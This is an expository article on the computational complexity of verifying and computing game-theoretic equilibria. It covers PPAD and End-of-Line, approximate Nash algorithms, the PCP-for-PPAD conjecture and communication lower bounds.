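A strategy for such a game can still be short if a finite machine carries it out. The machine has a few internal states, and its state determines what the player does at each position. To check one player, a program combines the graph with the other players' machines, so that each point in the combined graph records the current position and the state of every machine. The possible deviations are the paths through this graph, so the best response is a path that leads to the cycle with the highest average reward. The deviator may use unlimited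 memory, but only needs to know the current point in the combined graph.

Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both do and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. Both use tit-for-tat, a machine with two states that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Against this machine, a deviator's long-run average is 3 from always cooperating, 2.5 from alternating between defecting and cooperating, and 1 from always defecting. No other path has a higher average than the best of these cycles, so checking the three cycles is enough to show that none of the infinitely many possible strategies is a profitable deviation and that the two machines are in equilibrium.

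With 1,000 positions and three players whose machines have five states each, the combined graph for one deviator has at most 25,000 points. With 20 players, the maximum is 1.9 × 10¹⁶. A program can follow a path without storing the whole graph, so the check needs only polynomial memory. But if the number of players isn't fixed, the check is PSPACE-complete. The hardness follows from Dexter Kozen's 1977 result that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether some input makes every machine on a list accept. A deviator can face this problem when each opponent runs one of the machines and the deviation is profitable only if they all accept.

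A subgame-perfect equilibrium must remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including those the strategies would never produce. This excludes non-credible threats, such as the established firm's plan for a price war. A program checks this by repeating the test from every combination of position and machine states that some history could produce.

Tit-for-tat fails this stronger test. After one player defects once, the two machines take turns defecting, and each player averages 2.5. The player whose turn it is to retaliate could cooperate instead, which would restore cooperation and an average of 3.

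Deciding whether a suitable equilibrium exists can be much harder than checking given machines. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) studies whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff in a stated range. No algorithm can always answer this question for Nash equilibria of energy games, in which players try not to run out of a resource. For subgame-perfect equilibria of games with average rewards, the question is NP-complete.

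Brice also considers rational verification, which checks a single strategy. The strategy passes if it guarantees some property, such as a server never crashing, whenever the other players respond rationally. The checker has to consider every equilibrium among the others' responses instead of every deviation from one profile.

### Profiles that players keep returning to

If players keep switching to better strategies, play may never settle on one profile. A sink equilibrium is a set of pure profiles that these switches never leave, and in which switches can lead from any profile to any other. A pure Nash equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with one profile. In matching pennies, all four pure profiles form a single sink equilibrium, because the loser always wants to switch.

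Mirrokni and Skopalik (2009) prove in *On the Complexity of Nash Dynamics and Sink Equilibria* that deciding whether a given profile belongs to a sink equilibrium is PSPACE-complete for several kinds of succinct game. These include anonymous games and congestion games in which some players add more to congestion than others. Each improving move is easy to verify, but a path from one profile to another may need exponentially many moves.

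For the congestion games, the proof makes players' improving moves simulate a computer with limited memory. Some players' strategies record the memory, while others act as a clock and control which player can improve next. If the computer never halts, it keeps returning to its starting configuration, so the matching profile belongs to a sink equilibrium. If it halts, play eventually leaves that profile for good. Deciding whether the computer halts is PSPACE-complete.

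### The checks side by side

The table gives the complexity of checking each kind of equilibrium. In entries that mention payoff tables, the check is hard even though the input lists every payoff.

| Notion | Object checked | Deviations or alternatives | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Pure profile of a graphical game | One player changes action | polynomial time |
| Strong Nash | Pure profile of a graphical game | Any group changes together | coNP-complete |
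| Pareto Nash | Pure profile of a graphical game | Another Nash equilibrium that is better for everyone | coNP-complete |
| Correlated | Short list of pure profiles with probabilities, few actions per player | One player disobeys a recommendation | polynomial time |
| Trembling-hand perfect | Pure profile of a three-player game, from its payoff table | One player changes strategy while the others make small mistakes | ∃ℝ-complete |
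| Evolutionarily stable | Strategy in a two-player game, from its payoff table | A small group of mutants uses another strategy | coNP-complete |
| Evolutionarily stable | Strategy in a five-player game, from its payoff table | A small group of mutants uses another strategy | ∀ℝ-complete |
| Nash on a graph | One finite machine per player | One player uses any strategy, with unlimited memory | polynomial time for a fixed number of players, otherwise PSPACE-complete |
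| Sink | Pure profile of various succinct games | Series of improving moves by single players | PSPACE-complete |

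## Finding an equilibrium compared with checking one

Every check so far began with a given candidate profile. Anyone who has only the game must find a candidate first. A pure equilibrium may not exist. A mixed equilibrium always exists, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one, even in two-player games, where checking a candidate takes only a few sums per action.

### Guessing a pure equilibrium

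Deciding whether a game has a pure equilibrium is in NP if a strategy profile can be checked in polynomial time. If checking is coNP-complete, the decision problem is in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Schoenebeck and Vadhan prove that, for circuit games, the problem can be as hard as these two upper bounds allow.

For circuit games with two actions per player, the proof starts from a circuit C with n input bits. Each of n players chooses one bit and always gets a payoff of 1. Two more players get 1 each if C outputs 1 on those bits, and otherwise play matching pennies. If some input satisfies C, any profile in which the n players choose that input is an equilibrium. If no input satisfies C, the last two players always play matching pennies, and whoever loses gains by switching. A pure equilibrium therefore exists exactly when C is satisfiable.

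The earlier three-bit circuit C, which requires each bit to differ from the next, accepts only 010 and 101. The resulting game has five players and 32 pure profiles, eight of which are equilibria. If C also requires the first and third bits to differ, the game has no pure equilibrium. With 100 input bits, checking a pure profile takes 102 comparisons, but finding a pure equilibrium requires finding an input that C accepts.

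A two-player game shows why the second quantifier appears when players have exponentially many strategies. This time C takes two strings, x and y. Player 1 picks x and shows heads or tails. Player 2 either declines or submits a string y and also shows heads or tails. If player 2 declines, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 1/2. If player 2 submits y and C outputs 0 on x and y, the two play matching pennies. Otherwise, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 0.

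If C outputs 1 on player 1's x paired with every y, player 2 does best to decline, and the profile is an equilibrium. If C outputs 0 for some y, player 2 would rather submit that y and win at matching pennies, but then each player would keep switching sides of the coin in response to the other. The game has a pure equilibrium exactly when some x makes C output 1 for every y, and deciding whether such an x exists is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

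Searching for an equilibrium is easy when there are few essentially different candidates. In a symmetric game, 100 players can divide among three actions in only 5,151 ways, and checking each takes at most six comparisons. Gottlob and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms for graphical games whose networks are close to trees and whose players have few neighbours.

In a Bayesian game, a checker can test each type separately, but a searcher has to choose the actions for all types together, because player 1's best action for one type depends on player 2's whole plan, which depends on player 1's plan for every type. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that deciding whether a Bayesian game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even for symmetric two-player games. For Markov games, in which play moves from state to state, they prove that the same question is PSPACE-hard even if the players never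 observe anything, and still NP-hard if the number of rounds is finite.

They also prove that, in a two-player game given as a full payoff table, it is NP-hard to decide whether some mixed equilibrium gives the players at least a stated total payoff, or to decide whether the game has more than one mixed equilibrium.

### Random payoffs

Suppose someone fills in a payoff table at random, drawing each number independently from a continuous range so that ties don't occur. At any given profile, a player's action is the best of their m actions with probability 1/m. The players' payoffs are independent, so all n players are playing best responses with probability m⁻ⁿ. There are mⁿ profiles, so the expected number of pure equilibria is

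mⁿ · m⁻ⁿ = 1,

whatever the numbers of players and actions.

In a random game with two players and two actions each, the chance of no pure equilibrium is 1/8. Each player has a preferred reply to each of the other's two actions, which gives 16 equally likely patterns. Only two of these have no pure equilibrium, because the preferred replies form a cycle, as in matching pennies. Melvin Dresher proved in 1970 that the chance of no pure equilibrium tends to 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of actions grows, and later work extended this to growing numbers of players. About 37% of large random games have exactly one pure equilibrium, and 26% have more.

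With 100 players and two actions each, about 63% of random games have a pure equilibrium, but a profile picked at random passes the check with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Finding an equilibrium by trying random profiles would therefore take about 10³⁰ checks.

### Potential games

A potential game has a function of the whole strategy profile, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's cost whenever that player alone deviates. A profile with the lowest potential is therefore a pure equilibrium, because any profitable deviation would lower the potential further.

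Congestion games have such a potential. It is the sum, over all the roads, of the delays that each road would have with one driver, with two drivers and so on up to the number of drivers using it. In the earlier example of two drivers travelling from S to T, the claimed equilibrium has a potential of 6. If driver 1 switches to the route through the connecting road, that driver's delay rises from 3 to 4 and the potential rises from 6 to 7.

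This also gives a way to find an equilibrium. Players can start from any profile and make improving moves until nobody has one. Each move lowers the potential, so play never returns to an earlier profile. On the street grid with 840 segments and 100 drivers, if every delay is a whole number of seconds and at most 1,000, the potential is at most 84 million and falls by at least 1 with each move. Play therefore reaches an equilibrium within 84 million moves.

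If the delays have many digits, the potential can be exponentially large, and so can the number of moves. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in 2004 that some congestion games have a starting profile from which every series of improving moves to an equilibrium is exponentially long. They also proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game by any method is complete for PLS, the class of search problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for PLS-complete problems. The class CLS, mentioned earlier with network congestion games, is the overlap of PLS and PPAD.

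### Following a line to its end

Every finite game has a mixed equilibrium, so any difficulty must lie in finding one. That search can't be NP-hard in the usual sense unless NP equals coNP, because checking an equilibrium is easy. Suppose a program could turn any formula into a two-player game and use any equilibrium of that game to tell whether the formula is satisfiable. If the formula were unsatisfiable, an equilibrium would be a short proof of that, because anyone could check the equilibrium and run the program.

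Papadimitriou introduced PPAD in 1994 to classify problems like this. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (2025) describes it as a subclass of the search problems whose solutions always exist and can be checked in polynomial time. The problems in PPAD are those where a solution must exist because a line with a beginning must also have an end.

PPAD's defining problem, End-of-Line, uses two circuits that turn n-bit strings into n-bit strings. One computes a possible successor for each string, and the other a possible predecessor. A link runs from u to v if the successor circuit outputs v on input u and the predecessor circuit outputs u on input v. Every string has at most one link in and one link out, so the strings form separate lines, loops and possibly isolated points. The string of all zeros has a link out but none in. The task is to find any other string at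 the beginning or end of a line.

With three bits, the links might form a line 000 → 101 → 011, a separate line 110 → 001, and a loop through 010, 100 and 111. The solutions are 011, 110 and 001. Checking one takes at most four circuit runs, two to look for an incoming link and two to look for an outgoing one. Following the line from 000 always reaches a solution, but a line through 100-bit strings can have 10³⁰ links.

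Nash's existence proof leads to a search of this kind. The proof uses a rule that adjusts each profile towards strategies with higher payoffs, and an equilibrium is a profile the rule leaves unchanged. Suppose for simplicity that the profiles form a triangle. We cut it into tiny triangular cells and colour each cell's corners red, blue or green according to the direction in which the adjustment moves them. The colouring rules ensure that the corners of the big triangle have different colours and that each of its sides uses only the colours at its two ends. If a cell has corners of all three colours, the adjustment moves them in conflicting directions, so it can't move any of them far, and the cell contains an approximate equilibrium.

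The search for a cell with corners of all three colors starts by entering the big triangle through an edge with one red end and one blue end. If the cell's third corner is green, the search ends. If it is red or blue, the cell has exactly one other red-blue edge, which leads to the next cell. The path can't visit a cell twice. It might leave through the side where it started, but that side has an odd number of red-blue edges, so at least one path that starts there must end inside. The cells are the strings in End-of-Line, and the circuits compute which cell comes next.

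This argument works only if a program can compute the adjustment quickly, and computing it takes the same payoff comparisons as checking a profile. Programs can do this for payoff tables, graphical games, polymatrix games, and game trees in which players have perfect recall. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) cites a proof by Etessami that finding an ε-equilibrium of such a tree is in PPAD for any number of players, even if ε is exponentially small. The argument doesn't carry over to general circuit games, because an exact comparison there can require solving a #P problem.

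### How a game can do arithmetic

In 2005, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete in games with four players. Within months, Chen and Deng proved the same for two players.

The proofs use games in which probabilities behave like the numbers in a calculation. Let x, y and z be the probabilities with which players X, Y and Z choose action 1. A fourth player, W, gets an average of (x + y)/2 for choosing heads and z/2 for choosing tails. Z gets 1 if Z chooses action 1 and W chooses heads, or if Z chooses action 0 and W chooses tails. Otherwise Z gets 0.

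If z were above x + y, W would choose tails and Z would respond with action 0. Then z would be 0, which contradicts z being above x + y. If z were below x + y, W would choose heads and Z would always choose action 1, which is possible only if x + y is above 1. So in every equilibrium, z is x + y, or 1 if that sum exceeds 1. For example, if x is 0.2 and y is 0.3, then z is 0.5.

Similar groups of players can multiply by a constant, compare two numbers or carry out logical operations. If each group's output is an input to others, the calculation can form a loop, and in an equilibrium every step must be correct at once. Checking given values takes one small calculation per group, but finding values that are correct for every group at once is as hard as following a line to its end.

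The proof replaces all these players with two lawyers, each of whom has half of them as clients. Each lawyer picks one client and an action for that client, and receives the payoff the client would. The lawyers also play a side game that makes them choose all their clients about equally often, so each lawyer's mixed strategy contains a probability for every client.

Chen, Deng and Teng proved that the two-player problem stays PPAD-complete even when ε is as large as 1/r, for some polynomial r in the size of the game, as stated in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026). An algorithm whose running time is polynomial in both the number of actions and 1/ε would therefore put all of PPAD in P.

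Finding an exact equilibrium with three or more players falls into another complexity class, because the probabilities may be irrational. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-complete with two players and FIXP-complete with three. FIXP contains problems of finding an exact fixed point of a function built from basic arithmetic. The same two classes apply to a model of first-price auctions with private values, where finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete and finding an exact one is FIXP-complete.

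### What approximation algorithms achieve

A simple method finds a 1/2-equilibrium of any two-player game. Pick any action a for player 1, let b be player 2's best response to a, and let c be player 1's best response to b. Player 2 plays b, and player 1 plays a or c with probability 1/2 each. Player 1 plays a best response half the time, so can gain at most 1/2 by deviating. Player 2 is already playing a best response to a, so can gain only when player 1 plays c, which also limits the gain to 1/2.

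Polynomial-time algorithms lowered this to 0.3393 in 2008 and to 1/3 in 2023. In October 2026, Li and Li reached about 0.3095 in *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, with substantial help from OpenAI's Codex in designing the algorithm and proving the bound. Each algorithm can get as close as desired to its stated value.

The guarantees get worse with more players. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a guarantee of 1/2 for three players and a general method for adding a player. Each added player turns a guarantee of α into one of 1/(2 − α), which gives 2/3 for four players, 3/4 for five and 8/9 for ten. Since every profile is a 1-equilibrium, a guarantee of 8/9 is little better than no guarantee.

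For smaller values of ε, the best general method is still one that Lipton, Markakis and Mehta published in 2003. Take an exact equilibrium of a two-player game with N actions per player, and draw about (log N)/ε² actions from each player's strategy. If each player then chooses uniformly from their own sample, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound imply that the result is an ε-equilibrium with positive probability. At least one ε-equilibrium therefore uses only these short lists of actions. A program can try every pair of lists and check each one, in time

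N^O((log N)/ε²).

For fixed ε, this takes quasipolynomial time, which is slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential. With N = 1,000, N to the power log₂ N is about 10³⁰, while 2ᴺ is about 10³⁰¹. The method needs each check to be fast, because checking is its only way to tell whether a candidate is an approximate equilibrium.

In some games with many players, the exact limit of polynomial-time approximation is known, assuming that PPAD and P differ. If each player has two actions, a player who chooses between them by tossing a fair coin loses at most half the difference in their payoffs, so the players are in a 1/2-equilibrium when they all do this. Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos proved that finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-action graphical game is PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below 1/2. If the equilibrium must be well-supported, the problem is PPAD-hard for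 every fixed ε below 1.

Their proofs start from a puzzle called Pure-Circuit, whose variables can be 0, 1 or undecided. Besides ordinary logic gates, it has a gate with one input and two outputs. If the input is 0 or 1, both outputs copy it, and if the input is undecided, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. The proofs can therefore work with three values instead of arithmetic with small errors. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) used Pure-Circuit in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* to settle the older problem of circuits with approximate arithmetic, which Chen, Deng and Teng had introduced for their proof. Finding consistent values is PPAD-complete if each gate may be off by a fixed amount below 1/6, and takes polynomial time if that amount is 1/6 or more.

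### Satisfying most players

An (ε, η)-weak equilibrium relaxes an ε-equilibrium by letting a fraction η of the players gain more than ε by deviating. With 100 players and η = 0.05, up to five players may have such deviations. Refuting a claimed equilibrium therefore requires naming six players and, for each, a deviation that gains more than ε.

Weak equilibrium can be a much looser requirement than ε-equilibrium. If 100 players play matching pennies in pairs, any pure profile has 50 losers, each of whom could gain 1 by switching. No pure profile is therefore an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1, but every pure profile is a weak equilibrium with ε = 0 and η = 1/2, because the 50 winners cannot gain by deviating.

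In *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?* (2015), Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that finding a weak equilibrium can be PPAD-hard for some fixed ε and η above 0. They called this the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, after the PCP theorem, which implies that satisfying even almost all of the constraints is hard for some NP-complete problems. In terms of circuits, the conjecture is that finding values is still hard even if a small fixed fraction of the gates may be completely wrong. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) notes that the conjecture is equivalent to the hardness of finding weak equilibria in polymatrix games.

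OpenAI proved the conjecture in a manuscript dated September 25, 2026. It was one of the 372 results produced by an internal model and released on October 6, according to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it as a quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD, which means the proof's translation makes the problem only slightly longer. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) notes that a polynomial-time translation is enough to prove PPAD-hardness, but the shorter translation matters for lower bounds on running time. If a translation squared the length of the input, a lower bound of 2ⁿ for the original problem would become only 2^√n for the new one.

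The standard circuit problem can be hard only if the fraction of gates allowed to be wrong is small. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos give a polynomial-time algorithm for it when more than a fifth of the gates may be wrong, however small the error allowed at the others.

### Packing many players into two

The conjecture was attractive because, together with the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, it implies that the method of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta is close to the best possible. Under that hypothesis, solving End-of-Line takes time 2ⁿ, up to factors of log n in the exponent, where n is the length of the two circuits.

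The construction starts with a polymatrix game with m players on each of two sides, in which each player has two actions and interacts with at most three players on the other side. Each side is divided into blocks of √m players. In the new two-player game, each player picks a block from their own side and an action for every member of that block. By the same reasoning as in the birthday paradox, two random blocks have a few interactions between them on average, and these interactions determine the payoffs.

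With 10,000 players on each side, there are 100 blocks of 100 players, so each of the two new players has 100 · 2¹⁰⁰ actions. In general, log N is about √m, so m is about (log N)². If the polymatrix game takes time 2ᵐ to solve, the two-player game takes about

2^((log N)²) = N^(log N).

An approximate equilibrium of the two-player game can neglect a few blocks with little loss of payoff, so it gives good strategies to most of the original players but not necessarily to all. The argument therefore works only if weak equilibria, in which most players but not all need good strategies, are hard to find.

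In *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016), Aviad Rubinstein proved the quasipolynomial lower bound without the conjecture, assuming only the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. His result applies to some small fixed ε.

If ε shrinks as the game grows, the argument with equal blocks gives a lower bound of only about N^((log N)/ε), while the algorithm takes N^((log N)/ε²). At ε = 0.01, the exponents differ by a factor of 100. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) closed this gap, using proofs generated with an OpenAI model. One player gets small blocks of t players and the other gets large blocks of m/t, so two blocks still have about one interaction between them.

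Allowing every combination of actions in a large block would give that player far too many strategies, so Golowich allows only about 2ᵗ combinations. This shrinks the relevant payoff differences to about t/√m of their previous size. An ε-equilibrium is informative only if ε is below these differences, so t is about ε√m. Since log N is about t, m is about (log N)²/ε², and a problem that takes time 2ᵐ again takes about as long as the algorithm. The result covers values of ε that shrink more slowly than 1/√N. It originally relied on both the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture and the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, but since October it has needed only the second.

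### Hardness for every ε below 1

Rubinstein's bound leaves open whether some larger ε, such as 0.9, is achievable in polynomial time for every fixed number of players. Deng and colleagues proved in October 2026, with help from OpenAI models, that if the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD is true, it isn't. Under that hypothesis, for any fixed ε below 1, there is a fixed number of players for which finding an ε-equilibrium takes at least roughly quasipolynomial time in the length of the full payoff table, even in symmetric games where all payoffs are 0 or 1.

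The proof turns a two-player game G, which is hard for one small tolerance, into a game H with more players. Each player of H submits a list of pure profiles of G, one for each round of a contest. Every list starts with the same weight. In each round, each list's current entry gets a score for how well its actions would do in G against the weighted mix of all current entries. The lists with the lowest scores then lose weight, so that the total weight falls by a fixed fraction. A player gets 1 if their list keeps its full weight to the end, and 0 otherwise.

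If each round keeps 95% of the weight, less than 5% remains after 59 rounds. The average payoff in H is therefore below 0.05, whatever the players do.

Suppose someone supplies a profile of H. For each round, a program computes the mix of G's actions in the remaining weight and tests whether nearly all of that mix scores close to the highest possible. If a round passes, its mix is an approximate equilibrium of G. If every round fails, a substantial part of the weight in each round lies on entries that score well below the best one. The rules take enough weight from those entries to leave the best one untouched. Any player could then submit a list of the best entry from each round and, if H has enough players, get a payoff close to 1.

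In that case, the players could gain more than 0.9 on average by deviating, so the profile isn't a 0.9-equilibrium. Therefore, every 0.9-equilibrium of H yields an approximate equilibrium of G. The argument uses only the average gain, so it also covers weak equilibria, even if the definition allows 90% of the players to have large profitable deviations.

For the problem to stay hard as ε approaches 1, the number of players has to grow. A known algorithm finds a (1 − 1/n)-equilibrium with n players in polynomial time for any fixed n, so finding a 0.9-equilibrium is easy with up to ten players. The hardness proof requires far more players than that, and the exact number at which the problem becomes hard is unknown.

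### Which lower bounds survived October 2026

The refutation of the ordinary exponential time hypothesis doesn't refute the version for PPAD. One can write End-of-Line as a satisfiability problem, so the new algorithms solve it slightly faster than 2ⁿ. But Deng and colleagues note that they shrink the exponent only by a factor involving log n, which the PPAD version already allows.

In 2015, Braverman, Ko and Weinstein proved under the ordinary hypothesis that finding an approximate equilibrium whose total payoff is close to the best possible takes quasipolynomial time in two-player games. That proof no longer holds because the hypothesis failed. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows how to recover many such bounds from a weaker hypothesis, proposed by Stearns and Hunt in 1990, that satisfiability for formulas of length L can't be solved in time 2 to the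 power L^(1−c) for any fixed c above 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this hypothesis, because their exponent is larger than L^0.99, or any other fixed power of L below 1, once L is large enough. The paper's method weakens the bounds by only an arbitrarily small amount in the exponent and covers translations that take subexponential time, so it should apply to this result too.

| Task | Lower bound | Assumption | Status in December 2026 |
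|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, ε of 1 over a certain polynomial | more than polynomial time | PPAD differs from P | unproved but unaffected |
| Two-action graphical game, fixed ε below 1/2 | more than polynomial time | PPAD differs from P | unproved but unaffected |
| Two players, some small fixed ε | roughly quasipolynomial time | exponential time hypothesis for PPAD | unproved but unaffected |
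| Two players, slowly shrinking ε | about N^((log N)/ε²) | the same hypothesis and PCP for PPAD | only the hypothesis is still unproved |
| Enough players, any fixed ε below 1 | roughly quasipolynomial time | exponential time hypothesis for PPAD | unproved but unaffected |
| Two players, near-best total payoff | roughly quasipolynomial time | ordinary exponential time hypothesis | assumption false, slightly weaker bound likely |

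### Counting questions and messages

Some lower bounds need no unproved assumption because they measure how much information a program must collect, not how long it must compute. Suppose a program can learn about a game only by querying the payoffs at one pure profile at a time. Rubinstein proved that, for some constants ε and η above 0, finding an (ε, η)-weak equilibrium of a game with n players and two actions each can take a number of queries exponential in n. Ordinary ε-equilibria are at least as hard to find.

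Checking an equilibrium takes far fewer payoff queries than finding one. With 100 players, two actions each, a tolerance of ε = 0.05 and a 1% chance of error, the sampling test needs 33,910 draws and 200 payoffs per draw, or about 6.8 million queries. For mixed profiles, the contrast depends on allowing a tolerance, because an exact check can take exponentially many queries, as the example from Hart and Nisan showed. An exact check of a pure profile in the same game takes only 200 queries.

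The gap is even wider if each player knows their own payoffs but not anyone else's, and the players can send one another messages. To check a profile, each player works out whether they could gain by deviating and announces the answer. For 100 players, that takes 100 bits in total. (The count ignores computing time, which may be long if many players randomise.)

Hart and Mansour proved in 2010 that finding a pure equilibrium can take a number of bits of communication that grows exponentially with the number of players. A variation on the circuit game shows why. Suppose n players choose one bit each and always get 1. One pair of players has a private list of n-bit strings and plays matching pennies unless the string formed by the n players' bits is on it. A second pair does the same with its own private list. A pure equilibrium exists exactly when some string is on both lists. By a standard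 theorem, two parties who hold such lists need to exchange on the order of 2ⁿ bits to find out whether the lists share a string, even if they may toss coins and accept a small chance of error. To check a proposed string, each pair only has to look it up on its own list.

Babichenko and Rubinstein extended the exponential bound to approximate equilibria, including weak ones. They also proved that when two players have N actions each, the number of bits they must exchange to find an ε-equilibrium, for some fixed ε, grows at least as fast as a fixed power of N. Göös and Rubinstein later raised that power to almost 2, so the players can do little better than send a whole payoff table. With 1,000 actions each, a table has a million entries, but two players who are given a candidate equilibrium need to send only one bit each to confirm or reject it.

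These bounds also limit how fast players can learn. If players adjust their strategies using only their own payoffs and what they see others do, they communicate only through their moves. So no such procedure can reach an approximate Nash equilibrium quickly in every large game, even if the players can compute instantly.
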